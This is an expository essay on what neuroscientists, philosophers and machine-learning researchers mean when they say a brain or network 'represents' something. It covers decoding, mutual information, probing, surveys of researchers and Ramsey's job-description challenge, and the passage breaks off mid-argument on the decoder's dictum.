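# Thin and thick senses of "representation" in neuroscience and machine learning

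## What it can mean to say that a brain or a network represents something

In neuroscience, machine learning and the philosophy of mind, a representation is an internal state of a system that is about something else. The state may be a pattern of firing across neurons in a brain or of activation across units in an artificial neural network, and it can represent an edge in an image, a face, a position in a maze, or a predator that is not there. Researchers in all three fields use the notion to connect what happens inside a system with the world outside it, but they disagree on when it applies. A neuroscientist who can work out from the activity of a brain area which picture an animal was looking at will often report that the area represents the picture. Many philosophers would first ask whether the rest of the brain uses that activity, and whether the activity could misrepresent the picture.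 *What are we talking about?*, an essay by a group of scientists and philosophers on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes meanings that run from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a full model of the world that works "offline". The group adds that its members' own views on the word are often opposed.

### One neuron, faces and houses

In a hypothetical experiment, a monkey sees pictures of faces and houses, equally often and in random order, while an experimenter records from one neuron. The neuron fires on 90% of the face trials and 10% of the house trials. Someone who sees only the recording can best guess the picture by saying "face" when the neuron fired and "house" when it did not. This rule is right on 90% of the trials of each kind, compared with 50% for random guessing. A rule like this, which takes recorded activity as input and outputs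 a guess about the stimulus, is called a decoder, and decodable information is whatever a decoder can recover.

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much the guesser learns from the recording. Before a trial the two pictures are equally likely, so the guesser's uncertainty is 1 bit. When the neuron fires, the guesser should put 90% on a face and 10% on a house, and when it doesn't fire, the reverse. If one of two possibilities has probability p, the remaining uncertainty is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and H(0.1) is about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between neuron and picture is the average reduction in uncertainty, which here is 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits. It is symmetric, so someone who saw only the pictures would learn 0.53 bits about the neuron on average.

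These numbers can stay the same even when much else about the neuron changes. Suppose first that a surgeon cuts its axon, the fibre that carries its signals to other cells, and leaves its inputs alone. The neuron still fires on 90% of face trials and 10% of house trials, the decoder is still right 90% of the time, and the mutual information is still 0.53 bits. But the neuron can no longer affect what the monkey sees, remembers or does.

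Suppose instead that the axon is intact and the neuron's outputs drive recognition. When the neuron fires, the monkey presses a lever for "face", and when an experimenter silences it, the monkey misses faces it would otherwise have caught. The recording from this neuron looks exactly like the recording from the neuron with the severed axon, so no analysis of the recordings can tell the two apart. Someone has to intervene, by changing the neuron's activity directly and watching what else changes.

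Neurons can carry the same amount of information in different formats, and the format affects how well a decoder can use it. Suppose a pair of neurons replaces the single neuron. Each fires on half of the face trials and half of the house trials, so neither alone helps the guesser. On 90% of face trials the two do the same thing (both fire or both stay silent), and on 90% of house trials they do opposite things. The pair carries 0.53 bits, just as the single neuron did, and a decoder that compares the two is right 90% of the time. A decoder that can only check a weighted sum of their activity against a threshold is right at most 70% of the time.

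The restriction matters because a weighted sum is roughly what neuroscientists think a single neuron can compute from its inputs. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, give the retina as the standard real example. Its output contains the information needed to identify an object, but the visual system must process that output much further before a simple readout can extract the information. They compare this to an encrypted file, which is useful only to those with the key. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a more extreme example from language models. A code that assigns every sentence its own whole number has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's encoding does, but is far less useful.

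The neuron also fires on one house trial in ten. One can call this noise, because neurons are unreliable and the 10% simply reflects that the firing is strongly but imperfectly related to faces. On this view, nothing has gone wrong on those trials. One can also call the firing a mistake, because it stands for a face when there is no face, and the monkey presses the wrong lever as a result. The mutual information is 0.53 bits on either description. Calling the firing a mistake assumes that the neuron stands for faces rather than for whatever makes it fire, including a few houses, and the firing rates do not settle whether it does.

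Baker and colleagues illustrate the gap with prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eye. Someone who has just put them on reaches to the left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet her brain states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. The invented neuron can illustrate the same point. Suppose it instead fires on 10% of face trials and 90% of house trials. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits, but a monkey that continues to press "face" whenever the neuron fires will be wrong nine times out of ten.

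### The thin sense and the thick sense

There are four conditions that a state might meet with respect to some X: it carries information about X, the information is in a format that later stages could use, later stages actually use it, and the state can be wrong about X. The severed neuron meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The pair of neurons carries the information in a form that a single downstream cell could only partly extract.

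In the thin sense, a state represents X if it carries information about X, whether or not the system uses it. In the thick sense, a state represents X only if the system uses it as standing for X, so that the state can misrepresent X. The severed neuron represents faces only in the thin sense. The intact neuron that drives the lever plausibly represents faces in the thick sense, provided that its firing on house trials counts as an error.

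Many working definitions fall between the thin and thick senses. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's 2019 review of methods for studying brain representations calls a representation "explicit" if its format lets biological neurons decode the content in a single step. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers the idea that language models encode features as directions in their activations, distinguishes the claim that a feature has become decodable from the claim that later computation relies on it. Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be capable of error. Harding, writing about language models in 2023, required that a state carry information, that the system use it, and that misrepresentation be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation requirement because it adds no explanatory power. Baker and colleagues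 sort these varied definitions into three levels, from mere information to actual use.

### Natural signs

Philosophers have long used the term "natural sign" for something that carries information about its cause and cannot be wrong. Tree rings, for example, indicate the age of a tree. Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) mentions fingerprints on a gun, tracks in the snow, the honeybee's dance and the light of a distant star. Feser (2010), summarising Dretske's later essay "Misrepresentation", adds expanding metal, which indicates rising temperature, and a river that flows north, which indicates that the land slopes down in that direction.

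According to Dretske, such signs never mislead; when people draw false conclusions from them, the error is theirs. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, a commentary on Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior*, explains the reasoning with a doorbell. If only visitors press the button, the ringing indicates that someone is at the door, because the bell would not ring otherwise. If animals regularly press it, the ringing no longer indicates visitors at all, so it cannot indicate one falsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts measles spots with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles". If she has no measles, the sentence is still meaningful but false, whereas the spots never meant measles.

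Dretske built this into a definition. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. The face neuron does not meet this standard, because the probability of a face given that it has fired is only 0.9. One of Dretske's reasons for requiring certainty is that he thinks information should survive copying, and no threshold below 1 guarantees that it will. Suppose a second cell copies the first correctly on 90% of trials. The copy agrees with the picture on 82% of trials (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the cases where two errors cancel). If 90% were enough for carrying information, the first cell would carry information about the picture and the second would carry information about the first, but the second would not carry information about the picture.

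Scientists who measure mutual information use a looser notion than this. Mutual information comes in degrees and is averaged over many trials, and a value such as 0.53 bits doesn't specify what the information is about. The average also doesn't show whether the neuron made an error on a single trial, such as one on which it fires at a house. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) allows that some looser notions might still make room for error, because a signal could carry the information that there is a face, in the sense of making one likely, when there is none. Dretske instead brought in function. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, as many things do, but in Stich's account of the example the designer has given it the function of indicating temperature, so the strip can fail to perform that function.

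### How researchers find information in brains and networks

The decoding rule is obvious for one neuron, but real recordings cover many, so a researcher fits the rule to data. She trains a statistical model to predict the variable from activity on some trials, then tests it on the rest. Most researchers use a linear decoder, which gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activity and compares the sum with a threshold. Because a single neuron could plausibly do this, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, treat linear decoding as a way to ask what a downstream cell might extract. They also point out that a decoding model would ideally use brain activity to predict the later activity or behaviour it gives rise to, whereas most decoders use it to infer the stimulus. Such a decoder helps the researcher find what information is present and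 in what format, but it does not model anything the brain does. If it correctly identifies which of two equally common categories was present 90% of the time, the activity must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the category. Failure is weaker evidence, since a different decoder or a finer measurement might have succeeded.

In machine learning the same tool is called a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how probes are used on networks that process language. Researchers start with a network already trained for some task, such as judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. They run sentences through it and save the activations at one layer. Then they label the words with a property the network never had to report, such as part of speech, and train a separate classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations alone. If the classifier does well,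 the layer carries information about parts of speech, and the score can be read as an estimate of the mutual information between layer and property. But the classifier is not tested on the network's own task, so its score does not show whether the network's verdict on a text depends on parts of speech. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed such a dependence.

Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) applies decoding to brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Older analyses tested each site separately for a stronger response to one kind of stimulus, whereas MVPA gives a classifier the pattern of responses across many voxels. Suppose that one voxel responds with strength 2 to faces and 1 to houses, and its neighbour with 1 to faces and 2 to houses. Their average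 response is 1.5 to both, so the region seems not to distinguish faces from houses. But the first voxel's response minus the second's is +1 for faces and −1 for houses, so a classifier that receives both responses can tell the two apart. Its success does not show what the voxels contribute to recognition.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole systems without training a classifier. The researcher shows the same images to a monkey and an artificial network, for example, and records the pattern of activity each image evokes in each system. Within each system, she then computes how different the patterns are for every pair of images. Four images make six pairs, which gives six numbers for each system. If two pictures of faces evoke similar patterns in both systems, and a face and a house evoke dissimilar ones in both, the two sets of numbers will agree. This avoids having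 to match individual neurons to individual units, which would be infeasible. Baker and colleagues point out that the distances between patterns also determine how well a linear decoder could separate the images into any two groups, so RSA provides evidence about format as well as information. Like MVPA, RSA does not examine what happens downstream.

Machine learning researchers use "representation" in a sense that requires none of these tests. In "representation learning", any function of the input that is not constant counts as a representation of the input. The average brightness of a photograph is one, and so is the list of activations that a network's third layer produces from it. Learning a representation means adjusting the function until its output suits some purpose. Baker and colleagues describe one ideal, a representation that keeps everything in the input that bears on the task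 and discards the rest. In this sense a layer's output is always a representation, though engineers can argue about which representation is better. The severed neuron would also count, since its firing depends on the picture. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that if mental representation is just a matter of carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world.

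### How the thin sense became common

The methods of neuroscience favoured the thin sense from early on. An experimenter with an electrode picks the stimuli, records one cell and looks for those that make it fire, so the result is a relation between the cell and the stimuli that drive it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from there. Neuroscientists first asked what a selective neuron, such as one that responds to an oriented bar or a face, could explain about how the brain represents objects. They then turned to populations, on the idea that many cells carry the information jointly, and decoders suited this idea because they summarise a whole population in one score.

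Information theory supplied a unit, the bit, and a justification for ignoring what the rest of the brain does. Dretske described the discharge of a photoreceptor as carrying the information that a photon has arrived, and he insisted that information is objective and exists "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact or knows how to extract it." On this view, a neuron severed from the rest of the brain can still carry information. For belief, Dretske also required that a structure acquire the role of carrying the information, but a laboratory can measure the bits without adopting that part of his theory.

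Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen hold that a representational interpretation implies more than the presence of information, because downstream neurons must also use that information in a way that contributes to behaviour. They observe that researchers who call a linearly decodable population an "explicit representation" make the "tacit assumption" that this happens. Hu and colleagues want researchers to test for use, but they use the word "represented" only in the thin sense. They contrast information that is "merely represented", meaning all the information one could decode, with the information that later computations use.

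## What surveys of scientists have found

Papers seldom state assumptions like the one Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe, but two surveys and an informal poll have asked researchers what they mean by "representation".

### Definitions by email

For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) wrote to researchers in two fields that study the brain at very different scales. One uses MVPA to classify patterns of fMRI activity, and the other records place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Vilarroya searched for papers from 2010 to 2015 with "represent" in the title, abstract or keywords, and kept those that used the word for standing for something in the world, not in phrases like "Figure 1 represents". This left 266 corresponding authors, 132 from MVPA research and 134 from place-cell research.

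In spring 2016 he sent each of them a short email asking for their intuitive definition of representation, because he wanted actual usage, not a dictionary definition. He also asked whether representation can be measured, how (he suggested mutual information or reliable correlations), and whether the unit should be a cell, a local population or a network. Of the 266 authors, 102 answered, 14 declined and 150 never replied.

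All but one of the respondents described a relation between something neural and something in the environment. Vilarroya sorts their verbs into four families. Some respondents wrote that neural activity "points" to or "designates" a feature, which leaves open how it does so, and others that it carries information about the feature. Those who wrote "encode" seemed to mean a formal correspondence between parts of the neural pattern and parts of the feature. Those who preferred "map", "model", "mirror" or "copy" seemed to think that a representation shares the structure of what it represents, as a map shares the layout of a territory. Vilarroya warns against inferring a theory from a verb, and he thinks the four views may be compatible. He gives no count for each family, so we can't tell from the survey how common the information-carrying view is.

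Authors who agree that representations carry information may mean different things by "information". According to Vilarroya, place-cell researchers usually mean Shannon information, the statistical dependence between firing and location, while MVPA researchers usually mean content, such as the rabbit or banana that the activity is about. The replies did not make clear which sense the authors meant.

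Vilarroya thinks most of the authors could accept a minimal definition of a neural representation as a pattern of neural activity that stands for some feature of the environment "in the internal workings of the brain". This sounds closer to the thick sense than to the thin one. The face neuron with the severed axon would not meet this definition, because it stands for nothing in the workings of the rest of the brain. Yet the authors accepted almost any statistic linking activity to a feature, including linear correlation and mutual information, as a measure of representation. So they could define representation by its role in the brain and still count a correlation as a measurement of it.

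The design of the survey may have encouraged both answers. Vilarroya had selected papers that used "representation" to mean standing for something, and their authors defined it that way, as one would expect. His email had also offered mutual information and correlation as example measures, because readers of a pilot version had found the question unclear. At least one respondent saw the gap between definition and measurement, and wrote that some so-called representations will be "merely epiphenomenal", meaning that the experimenter can learn something from them but they have no direct bearing on how the brain works.

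### Seven criteria and two fields

Vilarroya then drew up seven criteria for a neural representation from the replies and the research literature, and judged both fields against them.

| Criterion | What it requires | MVPA | Place cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | Systematic rules define which patterns count | Met, though the brain's own code is unknown | Partly met; researchers still debate the code |
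| Self-contained | The pattern can play its role when the thing is absent | Partly met | Not yet met |
| Neurally sound | The measurement reflects the relevant neural activity | Undecided | Met, or nearly |
| Measurable | The thing represented is a physical quantity | Met | Met |
| Self-subsistent | The thing can be identified without looking at the brain | Met | Vilarroya's verdicts conflict |
| Meaningful | The thing matters to the organism | Undecided | Met |
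| Reliable | The link holds across methods and situations | Undecided | Met |

Two of the criteria require more than the thin sense does. A self-contained pattern can stand in for what it represents when an animal plans or remembers. Vilarroya suggests testing this by activating the pattern while the thing is absent and checking that it contributes to the animal's inferences as it would if the thing were present. This intervention would show downstream use, though he suspects it may be beyond current methods. Self-subsistence allows for error, because an observer who can establish that there is a fox in the field without consulting the animal's brain can say that the animal has mistaken it for a rabbit.

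MVPA does well on the formal criteria, and studies of imagined movement give it some support on self-containment, because imagining a movement and making it produce overlapping patterns. Its main weaknesses are that each voxel pools many thousands of neurons and measures them only indirectly, that the experimenter chooses the categories, and that classifiers are powerful enough to find a correlate for almost anything. If a scientist found activity that reliably tracked "things that weigh less than 125 g", Vilarroya would not accept that the brain represents this category without evidence that it matters to the animal. He recommends that MVPA studies include categories with no meaning for the organism, to check that the method finds only the meaningful ones.

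Place cells seem the stronger case because electrodes record their spikes directly and their link with location is among the most reliable in neuroscience. But most of the evidence comes from cells that fire when the animal is in the place they supposedly represent. The best sign that they can also represent places where the animal is not is that sequences of place-cell firing recur during rest and sleep. The cells also respond to odours, tones, rewards and goals, which has led some researchers to propose that the hippocampus tracks contexts, sequences or predictions. Vilarroya argues that contexts, sequences and predictions do not exist apart from the animal's dealings with its surroundings, so an observer could not identify them independently. In his detailed assessment, he concludes that place cells fail the self-subsistence criterion, but in his closing discussion he lists it as fully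 satisfied. He ends by suggesting that the hippocampus may guide the animal through situations instead of representing places.

The criteria are better evidence of Vilarroya's own views than of his respondents'. He quotes replies to support several criteria but does not report how many respondents endorsed each one. The survey therefore can't show that most neuroscientists would decline to call a state a "representation" if the brain never uses it.

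### Rating a fictional experiment

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used elicitation, a method from linguistics. They gave researchers a realistic case, asked which words they would apply to it, and inferred from the answers what they meant by those words. Asking for definitions would have made the researchers reflect on the words instead of using them.

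Favela and Machery sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised their survey on blogs, mailing lists and social media. 736 people completed it. They removed those who failed a check question, gave the same numerical answer throughout, or fell outside the target group of graduate students and established researchers. They also dropped the cognitive scientists because there were too few. That left 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

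Each participant read descriptions of four fictional experiments in random order. In a typical one, volunteers look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while a microelectrode records neurons in their fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. A graph shows the response over time. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The statements described the brain's response as representing the stimulus, being about it, identifying it, responding to it, processing it, or carrying information about it. Favela and Machery class the first three descriptions as intentional, meaning that they treat the response as standing for something, and "responding" and "processing" as causal. They included "carrying information" to see whether scientists would treat it as intentional or causal.

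They registered four predictions in advance. The first was that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike. The second was that scientists would care how specific the response was, but not whether it had a function or came from a neuron or an area. The third was that they would be willing to say that the brain misrepresents something, and the fourth was that philosophers would draw more distinctions than scientists did. To limit false positives, they called a difference significant only if p was below 0.005, and "suggestive" if p was between 0.005 and 0.05.

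Comparisons between groups of people may be less certain than their p-values imply, because the analysis seems to have counted each person's six ratings as independent evidence, even though someone who likes one description will often like the others too. Most of the main tests have about 3,083 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of ratings (520 people times six) and far more than the number of people.

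Near the end of the survey, participants answered a yes-or-no question: "Does cognition involve representations?" The overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said yes. They were much more guarded when rating the fictional experiments. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it and carried information about it, but their average answer on "represents", "is about" and "identifies" was "neither agree nor disagree". Answers clustered around the middle of the scale, so this average was not the result of two opposed camps cancelling out. In the first experiment, the choice of description explained about a fifth of the variation in ratings, while discipline explained less than half of one percent.

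The first experiment tested whether scientists expect representations at a particular scale. Half of the participants read about a single neuron recorded with a microelectrode and half about the whole face area measured with fMRI. The difference in ratings was not significant (p = 0.06) and explained at most a thousandth of the variation. Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept is not specific enough to settle what size of structure can represent. Another explanation may be that scientists think representations can occur at any scale, from cells to networks, as almost all of Vilarroya's respondents said. Someone who holds that view should also rate a neuron and an area the same.

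**Specificity.** In the second experiment, the area responded either to faces alone or to both faces and houses. Agreement across the six descriptions was higher when it responded only to faces, and psychologists were the most sensitive to the change. On "represents" alone, the difference was clear for psychologists (p < 0.001) but fell just short of suggestive for neuroscientists (p = 0.059). Judging by the test statistics and group sizes, the gap between the two versions was about 0.3 standard deviations for neuroscientists and 0.9 for psychologists, although the paper gives 0.1 and 0.3. The neuroscientists' result doesn't show that they are indifferent to specificity, because with 177 of them split between two versions, a true gap of 0.3 would pass the study's strict threshold only about one time in five. Even psychologists who read about a perfectly selective area did not, on average,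 commit to saying that it represents faces.

The third experiment bears most directly on the difference between the thin and thick senses. One group read only that the area's activity correlated perfectly with faces. The other group also received text and two figures showing the area as part of a larger network, to suggest that it contributes to recognising faces. The added information about function had a suggestive effect on the ratings as a whole (p = 0.009), but it explained only about 0.2% of the variation. The authors found no effect on "represents" in particular. They report that the information affected how participants described the response but apparently not whether they described it as a representation. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the analysis also found no sign that the information affected some descriptions more than others.

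**Error.** In the last experiment, a brain area that responds to faces also responds once to a house. Participants rated whether this response was an error, for example whether it misrepresented the stimulus. Contrary to the prediction, neuroscientists and psychologists both leaned towards disagreeing that it was, with average ratings significantly different from neutral (p < 0.001). Philosophers were less reluctant to call it an error, as predicted.

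### Thinking at one level and publishing at another

Baker and colleagues ran an informal poll at their poster at the 2024 conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience. They explained their three levels to each visitor: information (Level 1), useful or usable information (Level 2) and actual use (Level 3). Visitors then put a sticker, coloured by field, on a grid. One axis showed how they think about representations, and the other showed how they use the term in their published work.

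The answers varied widely, but nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one they think at. Some thought at Level 3 and published at Level 2, or thought at Level 2 and published at Level 1. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the levels mark a real distinction, but they stress that the sample was small and drawn from a particular audience.

People who stop at a poster about concepts of representation have probably thought about the word more than most of their colleagues. They also chose their positions in public, just after hearing the scheme explained. Even so, the poll offers a plausible explanation for the mismatch in Vilarroya's replies. The axis for published work was meant to capture the claims that researchers can support to a journal's standard. A neuroscientist may believe that representations guide behaviour but have only recordings, which support only claims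 about information or format. If so, the thin usage in papers comes partly from the methods and does not show that scientists have a thin concept.

### Do scientists hold the thin sense?

The ratings do not fit either sense neatly. Someone who uses the thin sense should rate "represents" and "carries information" the same, because for them the two mean the same thing. But in the first three experiments, participants accepted "carries information" and were neutral on "represents", and the differences were statistically significant. Favela and Machery describe this as a preference for causal and informational descriptions over intentional ones. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that neuroscientists have simply redefined representation as information, even if many of their papers read as though they had.

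Someone with the thick sense would be right to stay neutral about a bare recording, because it doesn't show whether the brain uses the response. But evidence of use should have made them more willing to say "represents", and the third experiment detected no such change. They should also have been willing to call the stray response to a house a mistake. Ben Baker, who is first author on *Use and usability*, suggests a pessimistic interpretation in his *Commentary on Favela and Machery* on The Brains Blog, a philosophy site. He suggests that scientists tend to see content in strictly causal terms and are unsure of, or sceptical about, anything more. In their *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery partly agree. They think nobody should take neuroscientists literally when they say, for example, that a brain state represents a value.

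The apparent indifference to use is less striking given how the third experiment described use. The fusiform face area is well known for its role in recognising faces, so many participants who read only about a correlation would already have known that the area does something. The extra text and figures showed that it belonged to a network but did not report how stimulating or silencing it affected recognition. A sharper test would have compared an area that drives recognition with one whose outputs had been cut. The experiment also covered only one notion of function, the causal contribution a part makes to a larger system. Baker proposes comparing an area that plays a role in a small process found in one species with an area that plays a role in a large, evolutionarily old process. He expects this to show whether scientists care about what a brain state is supposed to do. Favela and Machery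 doubt that mentioning evolution would have changed the answers, but grant that the question is empirical.

Scientists' reluctance to attribute error to a brain area also has more than one possible explanation. A reader of The Brains Blog suggested that they might want to know much more about what an area is doing before saying that it is doing it wrong. In the discussion below their *Precis* of the study, Favela and Machery conceded that their data can't exclude this. Their one argument against it was that responding to a single house does not seem to be what the face area is for. Another possible explanation is that the fusiform area in the experiment made only one stray response. Neurons are noisy, so a neuroscientist may put a single unexpected response down to chance, as one could with the face neuron that fires on one house trial in ten. An experiment in which the area regularly responded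 to houses as if they were faces, and led the volunteer to mistake them for faces, would have been a better test of whether scientists recognise misrepresentation.

### How to read a neutral answer

The meaning of the results depends on why participants chose the middle of the scale, which Favela and Machery attribute to uncertainty about what a representation is. The abstract of their preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), describes researchers as confused about what counts as a representation, while the abstract of the published paper mentions only uncertainty. Favela and Machery conclude that scientists should probably clarify the concept or drop it. In a *Commentary* on the paper, Richmond (2023) replies that a concept can be useful without dividing brain states into representations and non-representations.

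A neutral answer can also mean that the description left out information the participant needed. Someone with a clear concept of forgery who has seen only a photograph of a painting may neither agree nor disagree that it is forged. The answers in the four experiments can't distinguish missing information from uncertainty about the concept, because every participant saw a short summary and a graph. Asking participants what further evidence they would want could tell the two apart. Someone who asked for a lesion study would have a clear idea of representation, while someone who couldn't name any evidence would fit Favela and Machery's description.

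Participants may also have been cautious because of who was asking. Richmond suggests in a footnote that scientists who know that philosophers define "representation" very specifically may hesitate to use the word in front of them. The six descriptions appeared together, so a participant could see that "represents" was one option among several and might infer that the researchers meant something demanding by it. A neuroscientist writing for other neuroscientists has no such cue. Favela and Machery wrote that papers on the fusiform face area freely describe it as representing faces, and wondered why their participants were so reluctant to say the same.

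The near-unanimous yes to "Does cognition involve representations?" is also ambiguous. Inman Harvey, a long-standing critic of the concept who commented on the *Precis*, points out that some people treat representations as the thing that needs explaining, such as a person's ability to think about a unicorn, while others treat them as part of the explanation, as when someone attributes that ability to an internal state. Two people could both answer yes and mean different things. The answer is also compatible with the caution in the ratings, since someone can believe that cognition involves representations without believing that any particular response in the face area is one.

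### Who answered

Low response rates limit what either survey can show about neuroscientists in general. More than half of the authors Vilarroya contacted never replied, and the 102 who did may have been those most interested in the question. Favela and Machery's 736 participants equal about 5% of the addresses they emailed, and the response rate was lower still because some participants came from advertisements. Their paper describes the group as international, but 88% of the neuroscientists and 87% of the psychologists in the analysis were in the United States. Many were graduate students, though the results did not change when they repeated the analysis with PhD holders only. The sample was also too small to compare molecular neuroscientists with those who study whole systems, and the two groups could have quite different concepts of representation.

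All three studies asked researchers what they would say and did not examine what they had written. Favela and Machery explain that reviewing the uses of "representation" in even one discipline would be a "Herculean task". They list half a dozen uses from one article on finger movement alone, including "low-dimensional representation", "the cerebral cortex represents" and "well-represented in neural state space". In their reply to Baker, they suggest using text-analysis software to identify which concepts appear in the literature and which words cluster together. Such a study could show whether "represents" appears in the same places as "carries information", or whether researchers use it mainly after reporting an intervention. It could also test whether the pattern in the conference poll, which relied on people's impressions of their own work, holds in actual papers.

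Machine learning researchers are largely missing from this evidence. Vilarroya contacted only neuroscientists. Favela and Machery planned a broader sample but found it very hard to get scientists to take part. When Harvey raised the absence of AI researchers, they called the narrow sample "definitely one of the limitations of the project". Harvey, who worked for years on artificial neural networks, thinks that computer programming makes representations so familiar to people in AI that they take them for granted. If he is right, the neutral average may not hold for them. Because machine learning uses the word so freely, a researcher who rated a layer of a network might well agree immediately that it represents the picture.

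## The case that the thin sense misleads

Neuroscientists often accept a correlation as a measure of representation, even when they define representation by its role in the brain. Critics make four main arguments that this habit does harm. Three concern how little a reliable response or a successful decoder establishes. The fourth is that researchers use evidence that supports only the thin sense to draw conclusions that need the thick one.

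### 1. A reliable response may be only a relay

Calling part of a machine a pump describes what the part does. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that calling a state a representation should do the same, so anyone who posits a representation must explain how the state serves as one. Ramsey calls this demand the job-description challenge. A theory of what the state is about does not meet it. Ramsey thinks philosophers concentrated on content and wrongly assumed that a theory of content would also explain function. Ward (2026) restates the challenge by separating what makes a physical state function as a representation from what gives it its particular content.

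He applies the challenge to what he calls the receptor notion of representation:

1. Many theories in neuroscience and in connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, call a state a representation of something because that thing reliably triggers it.
2. Inside the system, such a state only responds to its trigger and sets off whatever comes next.
3. Relay circuits do that too, and nobody needs to call them representations.
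4. So a theorist could delete "represents" and "carries information" from the explanation without losing anything.

The face neuron with the severed axon does even less than a relay, since it sets off nothing. Ramsey's argument is more troubling for the intact neuron, because a face triggers the neuron, the neuron triggers the lever press, and an account of these two links alone seems complete. If Ramsey is right, evidence that the brain uses a state isn't enough for the thick sense, because the brain must also use it as standing for a face.

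Ramsey illustrates the difference with imaginary cars that steer themselves around an S-shaped track. In one car, a rod turns the steering wheel away from the wall when the wall pushes on it. In another, a rudder moves along a groove that copies the shape of the track, and the front wheels point wherever the rudder points. The rod is a receptor, and the wall's push on it explains the turn. Explaining how the other car turns at the right moment requires mentioning that its groove corresponds to the track. Ramsey thinks that classical computational theories, which explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols, meet his challenge because their symbols also serve as parts of an internal model. According to a review of Ramsey's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treating the symbols as representations shows how the system solves its problem.

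If receptors are not representations, much of current neuroscience is closer to behaviourism than its practitioners think. Ramsey points out that behaviourists such as Hull also posited internal states that mediated between stimulus and response. He concludes that many of the newer theories are not theories of representation, not that they are false.

In *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a discussion on The Brains Blog, one reader objected that a representation is itself partly a causal mediator of behaviour. Another replied that Ramsey claims only that mediation is not sufficient for representation. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, defends the receptor notion more directly. He starts from Ramsey's complaint that the notion is too broad, since the reasoning used to conclude that cells in the visual cortex represent edges would also imply that a Venus flytrap represents its prey.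 Akagi proposes applying the notion only to systems that one construes as organisms. He argues that this fits what scientists do, because they already reject the absurd cases. But the proposal only restricts where scientists apply the word, without identifying what a receptor does inside an organism that a relay does not.

Dretske provides the best reply. Suppose the monkey had to learn to press the lever. At first the face neuron had no influence over the lever, but rewards strengthened the connection because the neuron tended to fire when there was a face. The fact that the neuron indicates faces then helps explain why it drives the lever. Ramsey concludes that Dretske's account still fails the challenge, and the doorbell suggests one reason to agree with him. An electrician connects the button to the bell because visitors press it, but that doesn't make the wire a representation of visitors.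 The history explains how the part came to be there, but not what it does now.

Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist, thinks artificial networks can help meet the challenge. According to *Locating representations in the brain*, the introduction to a collection of papers, he argues that networks that recognise images through a hierarchy of layers resemble the visual system, so they can show how patterns of neural activity correspond to the world and why intelligent behaviour needs them. Michael Anderson and Heather Champion answer with a dilemma. If neural representations must share a physical structure with what they represent, the networks are not equivalent to them, because the networks correspond to the world only mathematically. If physical structure isn't required, neural representations no longer do the job that a theory of mental representation needs them to do. By Ramsey's standard,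 the first half of this dilemma is weak. He accepts the symbols of classical computer models as representations, and a street map in a phone's memory can guide a driver although nothing in the chip is laid out like the streets.

Ramsey is right that a reliable response, which is all the thin sense requires, doesn't explain behaviour by itself. But a receptor's signal may do more than trigger one fixed response, so not every receptor is just a relay. Ward proposes that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be decoupled from particular behaviours. By that test, the face neuron would be a relay if it could only ever cause a lever press. It would have a better claim to be a representation if the monkey could also use its signal to remember the face or to look away. Even where Ramsey is right, he has shown that the word "representation" adds nothing to the explanation,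 which doesn't necessarily mislead anyone.

### 2. What a decoder finds may not be what the brain uses

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum. The dictum holds that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. Their own definition of representation is not philosophically demanding. It requires an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. This is close to the thick sense, but does not require that the state can be wrong.

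They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as follows:

1. If a classifier can tell apart the activity in two experimental conditions, the activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, some decoder must be able to recover it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier is a reasonable stand-in for the brain's own readout.
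5. So if a linear classifier succeeds, the activity probably represents what the classifier recovers.

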